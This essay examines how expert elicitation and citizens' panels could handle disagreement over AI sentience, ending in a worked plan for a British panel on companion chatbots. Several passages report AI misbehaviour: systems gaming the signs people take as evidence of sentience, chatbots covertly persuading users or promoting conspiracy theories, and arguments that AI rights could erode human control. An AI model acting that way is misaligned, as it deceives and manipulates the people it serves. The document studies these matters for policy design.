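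### Agreeing that a rival view is reasonable

Birch asks specialists who disagree to accept that a rival theory is a realistic possibility, with enough evidence behind it to be considered in serious decisions, even if they do not accept the theory itself. He calls this kind of agreement a scientific meta-consensus.

He lists five positions on sentience in humans and other animals, and thinks every specialist should be able to recognise each as reasonable. On the narrowest, sentience needs brain mechanisms that only primates have. On the broadest, it needs only the midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as a structure in the centre of an insect's brain. Someone convinced of the narrowest position can still accept that the other four are reasonable.

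The list does rule some theories out. Birch sees no reason for policymakers to plan around a theory that puts consciousness in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normal mental abilities. Someone who went by neuron counts alone would guess that consciousness happens there, because the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex.

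Birch also leaves out the view that all living things are conscious, and Lakhany objects to this omission. Birch partly answers the objection in his book, where he argues that people who hold this view can accept the list as a guide to present decisions if they admit that their view is speculative, while still hoping for better evidence. Some of them will think this fair, but others will say that he has asked them to concede the argument first.

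The method is harder to apply to AI because all five positions are about brains. Birch would look for signs that an AI system has learned to reproduce features that certain theories link to consciousness. These theories belong to computational functionalism, the view that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, replies that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether computation could ever be enough. Crane also thinks that Birch fails to distinguish a simulation of a mind from a copy of one (a simulated storm, for example, produces no rain).

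A list for AI would therefore need a place for the view that no digital computer can feel anything. People who hold that view would in return have to accept computational functionalism as a realistic possibility, and some probably would not. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that consciousness is "extraordinarily unlikely" in AI that runs on today's kind of digital hardware. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees with them that current systems are not conscious but calls their claim about future ones a stretch. Mitchell could probably sign a meta-consensus that kept the possibility open. The other three could sign it only if something "extraordinarily unlikely" can also be a realistic possibility, which depends partly on how small a risk has to be before we may ignore it.

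### The moral judgement inside the experts' verdict

Birch accepts that experts cannot identify a sentience candidate by science alone. He calls this a "mixed" judgement because someone also has to decide when the evidence is too strong to ignore responsibly. West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, argues that leaving this judgement to scientists breaks Birch's own principle that the public should authorise every significant moral judgement in policymaking, since scientists answer to no electorate. *Sentience and society* extends the objection to the values already present in scientific work and discusses democratic ways of managing them.

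Much can depend on where a panel sets the threshold for a "realistic possibility" of sentience. British government analysts use a standard scale that ties verbal labels to probabilities, and they call an outcome a realistic possibility only if its probability is at least about 40 per cent. Birch considers this threshold unwarranted. An expert panel that used the scale might find that no AI system it assessed had a realistic possibility of being sentient, while a panel with a threshold of 1 per cent might find that several did, even if the two panels agreed on all the evidence.

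Birch wrote the book before these criticisms appeared, but parts of it can be used to answer them. Calling something a sentience candidate only starts a discussion, and the citizens may decide that no precaution is worth taking. To call something a candidate, the experts also need positive evidence of sentience, and being unable to rule it out is not enough. Birch admits that experts will make some value judgements when they choose their words, but he points out that a citizen can ask why they described something as "highly likely".

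These replies work well if the experts set the threshold too low, since the citizens will hear a weak case and can decline to act on it. But they fail if the experts set it too high, because no citizens' panel then meets to question the experts' choice of words. The investigation priority category helps a little, because the experts would at least have to name the systems they were unsure about. West's objection still holds for any system they dismiss altogether.

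### Collecting the experts' judgements separately

West offers a "friendly amendment", which is to replace the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, in which specialists give their judgements separately and put their reasons and uncertainty on record. West's argument for it is that it makes the experts' value judgements clear and open to democratic oversight. There are several versions of the method, but a typical one goes like this:

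1. The organisers publish their criteria for choosing specialists, then recruit them and list their interests.
2. They write questions precise enough that two specialists will not read them differently.
3. They send everyone the same file of evidence.
4. Each specialist answers alone, giving a best estimate, a lowest and a highest plausible figure, and reasons.
5. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the specialists discuss why they differ.
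6. Each specialist revises their answer alone. Nobody has to agree with anybody.
7. The organisers publish every final answer with its reasons.

Suppose five specialists consider whether a particular version of a chatbot is sentient. The organisers ask each of them how likely it is that the right computations are enough for sentience, and how likely it is that this chatbot is sentient if they are. To keep the sums simple, all five think the chatbot cannot be sentient if computation is not enough. Multiplying the two answers gives each specialist's overall estimate. The names and numbers are invented.

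| Specialist | Computation could be enough | This chatbot is sentient, if so | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Baker | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Chen | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Diaz | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Evans | 80% | 30% | 24% |

Citizens who heard only that "experts are divided" would not learn what the experts disagree about or whether more evidence could help. Diaz's overall estimate is 100 times as high as Adams's, yet they gave the same answer about the chatbot. They disagree only about whether a computer could ever be sentient, so more tests of this chatbot would not resolve their disagreement. Chen and Diaz nearly agree on the theory and differ mainly about the chatbot, so examining it more closely might narrow their disagreement.

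The table also separates the estimates from the threshold a system must meet to count as a sentience candidate. The five overall estimates average about 7.4 per cent, and their median, or middle value, is 2 per cent. The chatbot qualifies on both measures if the threshold is 1 per cent and on neither if it is 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, it qualifies on the average but not on the median. Somebody accountable to the public should therefore choose both the threshold and the way of combining the estimates, ideally before the estimates come in.

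Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues propose a much fuller calculation of the same kind in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). They sort theories of consciousness by the level at which each locates it: a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical structure of cause and effect, its organisation as a living thing, or its relationship with its surroundings. They then assess current AI systems against indicators for each level, and combine the results with how credible each theory is. The 14 authors include Seth, who doubts that AI will ever be conscious, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. This suggests that people with different views and interests can agree on a map of the dispute, as the French nuclear experts did in 2019. To draw their map, however, the 14 authors had to assume that experience depends on how a system is organised, which not everyone accepts.

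### What elicitation cannot fix

The biggest weakness of elicitation is that its result depends on which experts the organisers choose. If they had replaced Adams and Baker with two people whose overall estimates were 20 and 30 per cent, the median would have risen from 2 to 20 per cent, even if they had followed the procedure perfectly and no specialist had changed their mind.

Any rule for choosing experts will favour some group. If organisers look for people who have published on AI consciousness, they will mostly find people who think the subject is worth studying, and miss those who think it is absurd. If they look for people who understand how the systems work, they will find many who work for the developers. The journal *Animal Sentience* has published 21 commentaries on Birch's précis, including one by Lori Marino titled "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient". Organisers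 could approach the commentators, but a commentator can be anyone from a philosophy student to a Nobel laureate, and the commentaries don't show how common each view is.

The organisers can at least show how much their choices mattered by also publishing the results with each school of thought left out in turn. Readers could then see whether the answer depends on any one school.

Expert estimates about sentience also cannot be checked against known answers, as estimates in some other fields can. Volcanologists have used expert elicitation to estimate the risk of eruptions, and in time everyone can see whether the volcano erupted. Some versions of the method give more weight to specialists who do well on test questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether any given machine is sentient, so specialists cannot be tested on that question.

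Some specialists think nobody can tell whether an AI system is sentient. If the organisers demand a number from them, it will mean very little, and if the organisers leave them out, the results will omit a serious position. It would be better to print their refusal to give a number, with their reasons, in the same table as the estimates.

### How the evidence differs from the earlier disputes

The earlier chapters of this story were hard enough for organisers, but on most factual questions they could expect evidence from somewhere.

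| Dispute | What could settle the facts | How fast the subject changed | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Field trials, for effects on wildlife | Over growing seasons | Companies, government and university scientists |
| Nuclear waste | Drilling and laboratory tests, except for the distant future | Over decades | Mostly the waste agencies, with some independent experts |
| Abortion in Ireland | Medical and legal records, though the main dispute was moral | Slowly | Doctors, lawyers and the women affected |
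| AI sentience | No agreed test | Within months | Mostly the developers |

Specialists on AI do not agree on what to measure, whereas in 2003 people who disagreed about GM crops could agree to count the weeds and insects in a field. Seth, Block and Tononi distinguish sharply between consciousness and intelligence. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it covers any ability a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI. Under their definition, a chatbot could pass every psychological test anyone invents and the results would be evidence only of intelligence. Someone who rejects the definition might see the same results as a reason to worry that the chatbot may be conscious.

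A chatbot's statements about its feelings are not much help either. In Ireland, six women told the members how the Eighth Amendment had affected them, and nobody doubted that they could feel. A chatbot can also describe feelings fluently, but Birch warns that a system or its designer may learn which signs people treat as evidence of sentience and produce them even if the system isn't sentient. He calls this the gaming problem and would discount any sign that a system may have gamed. A developer could also train a system to deny having feelings, so its denials would be weak evidence too.

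A developer could replace a chatbot during the 17 weeks that an average assembly lasts, leaving the experts' estimates to describe a system that nobody uses any more. Assemblies on nuclear waste don't have this problem, because the waste changes little while they meet. Birch proposes that regulation run ahead of the technology, with panels considering credible future systems as well as current ones. This keeps a panel's advice useful for longer but makes the evidence more speculative. Asking about features that many systems share, rather than about one product, would probably help.

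Fleming also remarks that the latest AI systems are "kept behind closed doors", which makes research difficult for academics. Andra likewise held much of the evidence on the French waste repository it wanted to build, but citizens could compare its findings with another firm's and ask for a new borehole. Outsiders cannot examine the inside of a company's model without its permission. Birch would require a licence for any company whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate, and would make the licence depend on a code of practice that includes transparency. Until a scheme like this exists, a panel would rely on whatever developers chose to release.

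A developer's interests could bias the evidence in either direction. A company that found signs of suffering in its product might face expensive restrictions, so it has a reason not to look. It might also gain from the impression that its product is almost a person. Mitchell thinks scepticism about the motives behind talk of AI welfare is justified, given the more pressing problems of a largely unregulated industry. A panel should hear about both incentives.

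### Making policy while the disagreement lasts

If there is no test for AI sentience and no prospect of one, a panel cannot rely on the experts eventually agreeing. Bales and Gabriel start from this point and ask how a society could handle the disagreement well. They expect some people to form emotional bonds with AI systems and believe them conscious, while others find the idea absurd. Readers may want to take into account the paper's connection to an AI developer, Google DeepMind, which lists it on its website.

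They see two ways for deliberation to help. People may find policies they all support for different reasons, or they may reach a compromise that gives every side something. Suppose a panel considers requiring developers to keep a copy of any system they withdraw. Members could agree on this without discussing consciousness. Someone who thinks the system might be sentient could support the requirement because deletion might wrong the system, and someone who thinks it is just software could support the requirement because investigators may need the copy after an accident.

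This works best for measures that require little money or effort. A moratorium on AI research is much harder to justify to somebody who thinks machines cannot suffer, although they might support one for fear of losing control of AI. Bales and Gabriel also admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and they think it needs mutual respect and what they call "democratic hope". An organiser cannot create either by writing a rule, but can damage both by treating one side's view as ridiculous.

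Organisers might be most tempted to leave out the side that thinks the discussion itself is dangerous. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that making AI systems legal persons would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because it is convenient.

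They think the architecture of current neural networks makes artificial consciousness unlikely, though they do not rule it out. In their view, even a conscious AI would not qualify as a natural person unless it had a single, lasting point of view with good and bad experiences of its own. They think today's most advanced systems are moving further from this as they come to work more like swarms.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that almost any rights for AI would lead towards a loss of human control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains that AI systems with a vote could soon outnumber human voters, because anyone can copy them. A company run by an AI would get the rights that companies already have, including the right to spend money on American elections, and Delaware is considering proposals for such companies.

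A supporter of precautions could answer that protecting AI systems from suffering does not require giving them the vote, since animal welfare laws have protected farm animals for generations without giving them political rights. But Hoel points out that AI systems, unlike farm animals, can argue loudly for their own rights. Alexander and Simon (2026) give a different answer in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that American law could allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI that was a natural person, provided that the switch suspended the system and saved its state so that someone could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Such a switch would address much of the worry about shutting down a dangerous system, but not the worry about millions of copies voting.

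From the opposite direction, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews Birch's book and two others. It finds that their arguments, taken at face value, point towards radical change, but that all three writers settle for modest conclusions. A reader who agrees with the review might want Birch to go further, while Hoel and Aguirre might see it as confirming their fears. Either way, a panel should ask what a small precaution might lead to, and the consistency test is a natural place to do so.

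An organiser could unintentionally exclude Hoel and Aguirre's case. Inviting only consciousness scientists would leave out the lawyer or political scientist needed to explain the argument about power. Asking "What protections should AI systems have?" would rule out the answer "None". The list of options also needs to include Hoel and Aguirre's proposals, such as registering AI systems, keeping them under human control, and making their decisions readable in court.

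They also recommend what Hoel calls "qualiaphobic" AI, which developers would build to have as little potential for consciousness as possible. The idea could appeal both to people who fear that machines will suffer and to people who fear that machines will gain rights. But Hoel (2026) overstates the case in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* by writing that no current or future theory could predict that such a machine is conscious. Some philosophers already think that everything is conscious to some degree, and nobody knows what future theories will predict. Since Hoel's organisation is promoting the idea, a panel should hear about it from both Hoel and a specialist who doubts that it would work.

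## A worked plan for a panel on AI sentience

Nobody seems to have held a public panel on AI sentience by early December 2026, though a few mini-publics have discussed AI in general. In late 2023, 11 people chosen by lottery reviewed the fringe programme of Britain's AI summit. Connected by Data (2024), which ran the exercise, reported that the participants came to understand AI quickly, even those who started with no knowledge of it. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) reports that the Belgian panel Petit and Oleart observed in 2024 produced nine key messages. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a Swiss assembly that met for four full days in November 2025. *Digital Minds in 2025* mentions a public workshop by PRISM, a partnership for research into sentient machines, but it took place at an AI conference, where the audience was not a cross-section of the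 public.

Opinion surveys suggest what views members might bring. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked members of the public and people who work on language technology whether AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness. About half of each group strongly rejected the idea. The practitioners were less dismissive of the idea that AI might need something like human rights. Forty-two per cent strongly rejected it, 17 per cent rejected it less strongly and 21 per cent were neutral, which leaves about a fifth who agreed to some extent. If these respondents are typical, a panel of 50 might begin with about 25 members who strongly reject the idea of AI thought and consciousness.

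### What carries over from the earlier cases

| Arrangement | Where organisers used it | Would it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the briefing from the public's questions | *GM Nation?* | Yes | Specialists do not set the whole agenda |
| Opposed specialists answering the same questions in writing | France, 2019 | Yes | Readers can see who disagrees, and about what |
| Next-day answers to members' questions | Embryo editing jury | Yes | Members need help most on an unfamiliar subject |
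| Finding a like-minded specialist when a group stays away | Britain and France | Yes | Most views have supporters outside any one group |
| Opposed sides on the oversight board | *GM Nation?* | With changes | There are more than two sides, so neutral people need the last word |
| Members voting for witnesses by name | South Australia | With changes | A majority could fill every place unless organisers reserve some |
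| Each side writing its own chapter | South Korea | With changes | Each side must also answer the others |
| Weighted scoring | Britain's nuclear waste committee | With changes | It can compare precautions but cannot tell anyone whether a system feels |
| Asking for new independent tests | France, 2014 | With changes | Developers control access to their systems |
| Specialists checking the briefing against accepted science | Climate Assembly UK | No | On sentience there is no accepted answer |
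| Neutral experts on the facts | Ireland | No, except on law and engineering | Nearly every specialist on sentience holds a disputed view |
| Testimony from those affected | Ireland | No, for the AI itself | Its account of its feelings may only reflect its training |
| Overseers from partner organisations | Prajateerpu | No | Critics can object to them before hearing any evidence |

The most useful methods to borrow are those that put a disagreement on display.

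### What an assembly on AI should decide

Campaigners want citizens to decide much larger questions about AI than whether it can feel. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* announced a 2026 report with recommendations to the Scottish and British governments.

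The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, makes the most ambitious case. She objects that economists, forecasters and company heads discuss the future of AI as if the public were only an audience. She would have preferred a global process held in person, but thinks there may be too little time, so she proposes three stages:

1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and never do, and AI models turn the answers into a draft.
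2. People from different countries discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies feed their results into a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the draft.

Landemore has some evidence that companies can do this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Landemore also advised a similar programme at OpenAI, but she thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

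She admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. Her first stage has a further problem on AI sentience, because the companies' chatbots would collect and summarise opinions about how companies should treat chatbots. Her third stage suits AI sentience much better.

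Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports assemblies but would give them fewer tasks. They are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Because officials have to act quickly in an emergency, Xiyue would have an assembly set limits in advance on what they may do.

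Diagnosing sentience is not urgent in the same way, but it is at least as specialised. Xiyue's division of tasks therefore gives much the same result as Birch's, with specialists describing the risk and citizens choosing the response. The idea of emergency limits is also useful, because a panel could decide now what a regulator may do if strong evidence of suffering appears next year, such as stopping new releases for 30 days.

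An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that assemblies chosen by lot assume disinterested individuals who exchange reasons, and so neglect the organised groups through which people usually act in politics. It cites President Macron's assemblies in France as an apparent failure. Landemore and Xiyue both cite the French climate convention as a success, but they judge it by whether citizens could write workable proposals, while the essay judges assemblies by whether they made people less disaffected. An organiser can meet part of the objection by letting organised groups add policy options and challenge evidence, but that does little for AI systems, which have no organisation of their own.

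The philosopher Cristina Lafont worries that people outside a panel, who have not heard its evidence, would be asked to defer to a decision whose reasons they may not understand. Birch replies that politicians have good reason to follow a panel's advice on a narrow question, provided it fits their main promises to voters. If a panel recommended a moratorium on AI but the government had won an election on a promise to invest in AI, he would hold a referendum as a last resort.

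### The question and the people who oversee it

The plan that follows is an illustration, and nobody has tried it. It assumes a British panel of 50 members that meets on six Saturdays, two weeks apart, and answers this question:

*Specialists disagree about whether companion chatbots can have experiences that feel good or bad. What, if anything, should the government require of the companies that provide them?*

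A companion chatbot here means a language model that keeps the same personality from one conversation to the next, remembers its user and talks as a friend would. Defining it by these features rather than by product name keeps the question relevant as products change. The words "if anything" let members answer that the government should do nothing. The invitation describes the topic as technology policy and does not mention feelings, so that people with strong views on AI sentience have no special reason to reply.

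Birch recommends at least 150 members, so a panel of 50 is a compromise. Fifty people can discuss a witness list properly, which the 328 people on South Australia's panel could not. But a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have about a 36 per cent chance of being absent from a randomly chosen panel of 50, compared with 5 per cent for a panel of 150. Based on the Institute for Government's average costs per member per day, the six meetings would cost roughly £110,000 to £300,000, excluding payments to the specialists.

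A House of Commons committee commissions the panel, because government departments that promote AI investment have a stake in the answer. The committee does not choose the overseers. The parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, appoints five: a retired judge, a statistician, an editor who has dealt with complaints at a newspaper, and two people who have sat on earlier assemblies. The ombudsman publishes the names in draft and answers objections in print. The overseers have the final say on these matters:

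1. Which families of view get places, and which witness belongs in which.
2. Whether the briefing lists a point as agreed or disputed.
3. Whether members need to hear a correction.
4. Whether to postpone a meeting.
5. Whether a complaint about the final report is justified.

The overseers publish each ruling with its reasons, and their own assessment at the end, without asking the organisers' permission. They cannot change what the members recommend. Some people will still distrust an ombudsman who is part of the state, but at least nobody who funds or runs the panel chooses the overseers.

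Everyone who handles the evidence declares their financial interests and other ties from the past five years. Ties to AI developers include salaries, grants, shares and consulting fees, as well as free computing time and early access to models, which researchers can easily forget. People who campaign for or against AI rights declare that too, as do people with a book to sell on the subject. Overseers and organisers cannot have current ties to a developer, and developers cannot fund any part of the panel. Current ties don't disqualify witnesses, because some of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies, but a facilitator reads out a one-sentence summary of each witness's ties before they speak.

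### Estimates before the briefing

Sixteen specialists spend three months on a formal elicitation of the kind that West recommends. They come in fours from four families of view:

- Computation could be enough for feeling, and today's companion chatbots may already qualify.
- Computation could be enough, but today's chatbots have the wrong design.
- Feeling needs a living body or a different kind of hardware.
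- Nobody has grounds for a verdict.

Hoel and Aguirre might fit the second family or the third, because they think the architecture of current networks makes consciousness unlikely. The organisers draft this list, anyone can object to it for four weeks, and then the overseers settle it.

An open invitation would probably not produce this spread of views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert put the chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience at 90 per cent. That figure is useful as a description of those 67 people, but a briefing that relied on it would have left out most of the doubters. The fours, however, don't show how common each view is, and the briefing has to say so.

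Each specialist gives separate estimates for computation in general and for companion chatbots. Those in the fourth family may instead print their reasons for refusing. Everyone also names the observation that would most change their mind. For each precaution on the list, they estimate how much it would reduce the risk and state how confident they are. Birch suggests using the UN climate panel's confidence scale, which runs from very low to very high and reflects both the quality of the evidence and how much specialists agree.

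The specialists then answer one another in writing, as the French nuclear experts did, and the organisers build the briefing from the exchange, leaving out the specialists' estimates of how likely sentience is. On the first Saturday, each member privately writes down how likely it must be that companion chatbots can suffer before the government should act. A member might write one in 1,000 for a cheap measure, such as keeping copies of withdrawn systems, and one in five for a ban. The members see the specialists' estimates two weeks later. They can then change their thresholds, but the organisers publish both sets of thresholds so readers can see whether the estimates changed the members' values.

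The estimates will often fall on both sides of a member's threshold. Suppose one family's range is 5 to 30 per cent and another's is below 0.1 per cent, and only the first is high enough, by her own figure, to justify the cheap measure. She then has to decide whether the government should act when one serious group of specialists thinks the risk is high enough and another does not. She can decide this without knowing which family is right, because it is a judgement about fairness and caution, which she is as able to make as a professor is.

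### Six days and 530 minutes

| Day | What members do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learn how companion chatbots work, watch a demonstration and set their private thresholds |
| 2 | Hear the four families, see the estimates and say what is missing |
| 3 | Hear about the precautions and their costs |
| 4 | Hear the witnesses they asked for |
| 5 | Apply Birch's four tests and draft recommendations |
| 6 | Hear any last corrections, vote and write down their reasons |

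Birch suggests a whole day for each of his four tests of a precaution. This timetable gives the tests much less time because the members also have to understand why experts disagree about whether a system is a sentience candidate. In Birch's plan, experts would settle that question before the citizens met.

| Places | Witnesses | Talks | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the systems work | 2 | 20 min | 30 min | 50 min |
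| Computation is enough, and today's chatbots may qualify | 2 | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min |
| Computation is enough, but the design is wrong | 2 | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min |
| A living body or other hardware is necessary | 2 | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min |
| Nobody has grounds for a verdict | 2 | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min |
| Precautions | 4 | 40 min | 80 min | 120 min |
| Members' choices | 4 | 40 min | 80 min | 120 min |
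| **All** | **18** | **180 min** | **350 min** | **530 min** |

Only one of the two engineers on the first day works for a developer. The four specialists in each family choose the two who will speak for it, so nobody can accuse the organisers of picking a weak opponent. The precautions session has one supporter of strong protections, one person who thinks any protection would be a mistake, a lawyer and an economist. Questions get almost twice as much time as talks, because members can read a talk at home.

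The families get equal time because there is no agreed count of their supporters, and a facilitator tells the members that equal time does not mean equal support.

At the end of Day 2, the panel's five tables of ten members each write down the question they most want answered, and the panel reduces the five questions to four. For each question, the overseers approve a list of at least three possible witnesses, with short biographies, and members have a week to add names. Members then vote for witnesses by post, with one vote per question. They could use one of the four witness places for somebody to speak for the chatbots' possible interests. Birch would let them bring such people onto the panel itself, but with only 50 votes, a few new members who took the chatbots' side could decide a close result.

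### The log, and when the evidence reopens

Anyone, including the public, can challenge a claim in the briefing or a talk. The overseers rule before the next meeting, which opens with the corrections, and the organisers put each one in a public log. An invented entry might read:

| Claim | Challenge | Ruling | When members heard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, 11.40: "These systems forget you when you close the window." | A viewer sent a company's help page on saved memories | Wrong for companion chatbots, which store notes about their users | Day 3, 9.35 |

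Some evidence suggests that late corrections work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots argued for the theory and made people believe it more, but later corrections reversed the effect. Someone who has just discussed a single theory with a chatbot may give a correction more attention than 50 people in a Saturday session would, so the facilitators should also ask the people at each table whether the correction changes anything they have written.

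Birch wants governments to revisit decisions of this kind periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges. The organisers have to define "significant" beforehand, or the losing side could apply the word to any new finding. In this plan, they reopen the evidence 18 months after the report, or sooner if six of the 16 specialists, from at least two families, state in writing that something new would change their answer substantially. The same specialists then repeat the elicitation. If any family's range has crossed a threshold that most members set, the 50 members return for a day.

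### Whether members may use a chatbot, or hear one

Most members will have a chatbot on their phones, and the companies that make chatbots have an interest in the panel's conclusions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, at changing strangers' minds about British policy in typed conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses, but the AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

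The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. People were also very bad at noticing false claims, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation. Most of the effect had faded at follow-up five to ten months later, but a panel votes long before that.

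Everyday chatbot use looks much less worrying. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anybody into such a conversation. But organisers who called a chatbot as a witness would be forcing panel members into one.

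Eight weeks is close to the ten weeks between this panel's first and last meetings, so there is little reason to stop members from using a chatbot for recipes or work emails. Asking it whether it has feelings is closer to the open conversation, even if nobody has told it to persuade. The plan has three rules:

1. Members may use chatbots as usual, but the organisers ask them not to discuss the panel's question with one, and to tell a facilitator if they do.
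2. During meetings, members put questions to specialists or to a human information officer. Members who need software to translate or read aloud may use it.
3. No chatbot gives evidence as a witness. Members watch a demonstration instead.

Nobody can enforce the request in the first rule, and a ban would only teach members to hide it when they broke the rule. Some preparation on the first day should help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a plain label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also suggests that preparation helps.

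There is a reasonable case against the second rule, but it is weaker for questions about sentience. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so organisers might give each table a chatbot with the same instruction. That could work for the history of computing, but nobody can say which answers about sentience are accurate, and the chatbot's maker would have influenced how it described itself. Members would also get less practice at deliberating if a chatbot summarised their arguments for them. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle that people maintain by using it.

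The demonstration lasts 20 minutes. The two engineers type in prompts that the overseers have approved, some of which lead the chatbot to say that it has feelings and some to say that it has none. A facilitator reads out each reply, which the engineers limit to about 50 words because length and speed gave the AI its advantage over the debaters. The engineers then explain what they know about how the chatbot's maker trained it to talk about itself.

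*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote the replies in every case, but participants argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI, and were more persuaded as a result. Many thought an AI could not really hold an opinion and saw no point in trying to persuade it. Members who suspect a chatbot has a mind might therefore argue with it more than the others, and the demonstration would affect the two groups differently. Hearing the replies together, with specialists from opposing families there to answer them, should reduce this difference.

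If the chatbot can feel, the third rule silences the only party with direct experience, which is a serious objection to the rule. But members will have watched the same chatbot both claim and deny having feelings, so they could not rely on its testimony to decide whether it has them. If specialists ever agree on a way to tell whether a chatbot can feel, that would be a good reason to reopen the evidence and change the rule.

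### A refusal, a boycott and a new model

Suppose a developer refuses to hand over its data. The organisers have sent every large provider of companion chatbots the same published list of requests, including internal tests of how training changes what a system says about its feelings. One company replies that the tests are a trade secret. The overseers offer to send a specialist to read the tests on the company's premises and report only the conclusions. It matters that the overseers, rather than the company, choose the specialist. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, make a similar point about the pace of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), arguing that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies hire them and set the limits of their work.

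If the company still refuses, the organisers print the request and the company's reason in the briefing. The 16 specialists say how much the missing tests could change their estimates, so that members can judge whether the gap matters. Nobody tells members to assume the worst, because a company may want to keep its methods from competitors whatever its tests found. The company's engineer can still speak, but cannot cite favourable results from tests the other specialists have not seen. The organisers cannot compel anyone to hand over data, but members can recommend that the government require it, perhaps through the licences that Birch proposes.

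A boycott would do more damage. Suppose that, a month before Day 1, the best-known researchers who think feeling needs a living body announce that the panel makes nonsense look respectable, and all four of their specialists withdraw. The organisers look for replacements who hold the same view, and biologists and philosophers outside the group may be willing. If nobody comes, the family keeps its hour on Day 2. A facilitator reads out the group's reasons for staying away and a published statement of its case, which members discuss at their tables. The other families do not get the spare minutes, and the specialists' places stay open until the vote.

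A boycott can also skew the median estimate of how likely sentience is. Normally 12 of the 16 specialists give numbers, because the other four think nobody can tell. The median of the 12 estimates lies midway between the sixth and seventh lowest. If the four specialists with the lowest estimates stay away, the median rises to midway between the original eighth and ninth, which makes sentience look more likely. The organisers can show the largest possible size of this effect by also publishing the median with the four missing estimates counted as zero. If two of the four families stay away, the overseers postpone the panel, since its members could no longer hear most of the dispute.

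The release of a new model is the most likely of the three disruptions. For example, between Days 3 and 4 a company might release a companion that runs all day, keeps a diary and messages its user unprompted. It makes the front pages, and several members try it by the weekend. The overseers give the 16 specialists five days to say whether any of its features changes their estimate and, if so, roughly by how much. If fewer than six report a substantial change, a facilitator reads out the result on Day 4 and the timetable stays the same. If six or more do, and they come from at least two families, the overseers postpone Day 5 by a month and the specialists revise their estimates.

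This rule counts a launch as evidence only if specialists from more than one family think it is, so a company cannot derail the panel by timing a launch. The rule may be too slow for a model that really is different, because a month is not long to study a new system and the developer may publish little about it. In that case, the members could vote on the chatbots they have studied and add limits on what the regulator may do about the new one until they meet again.
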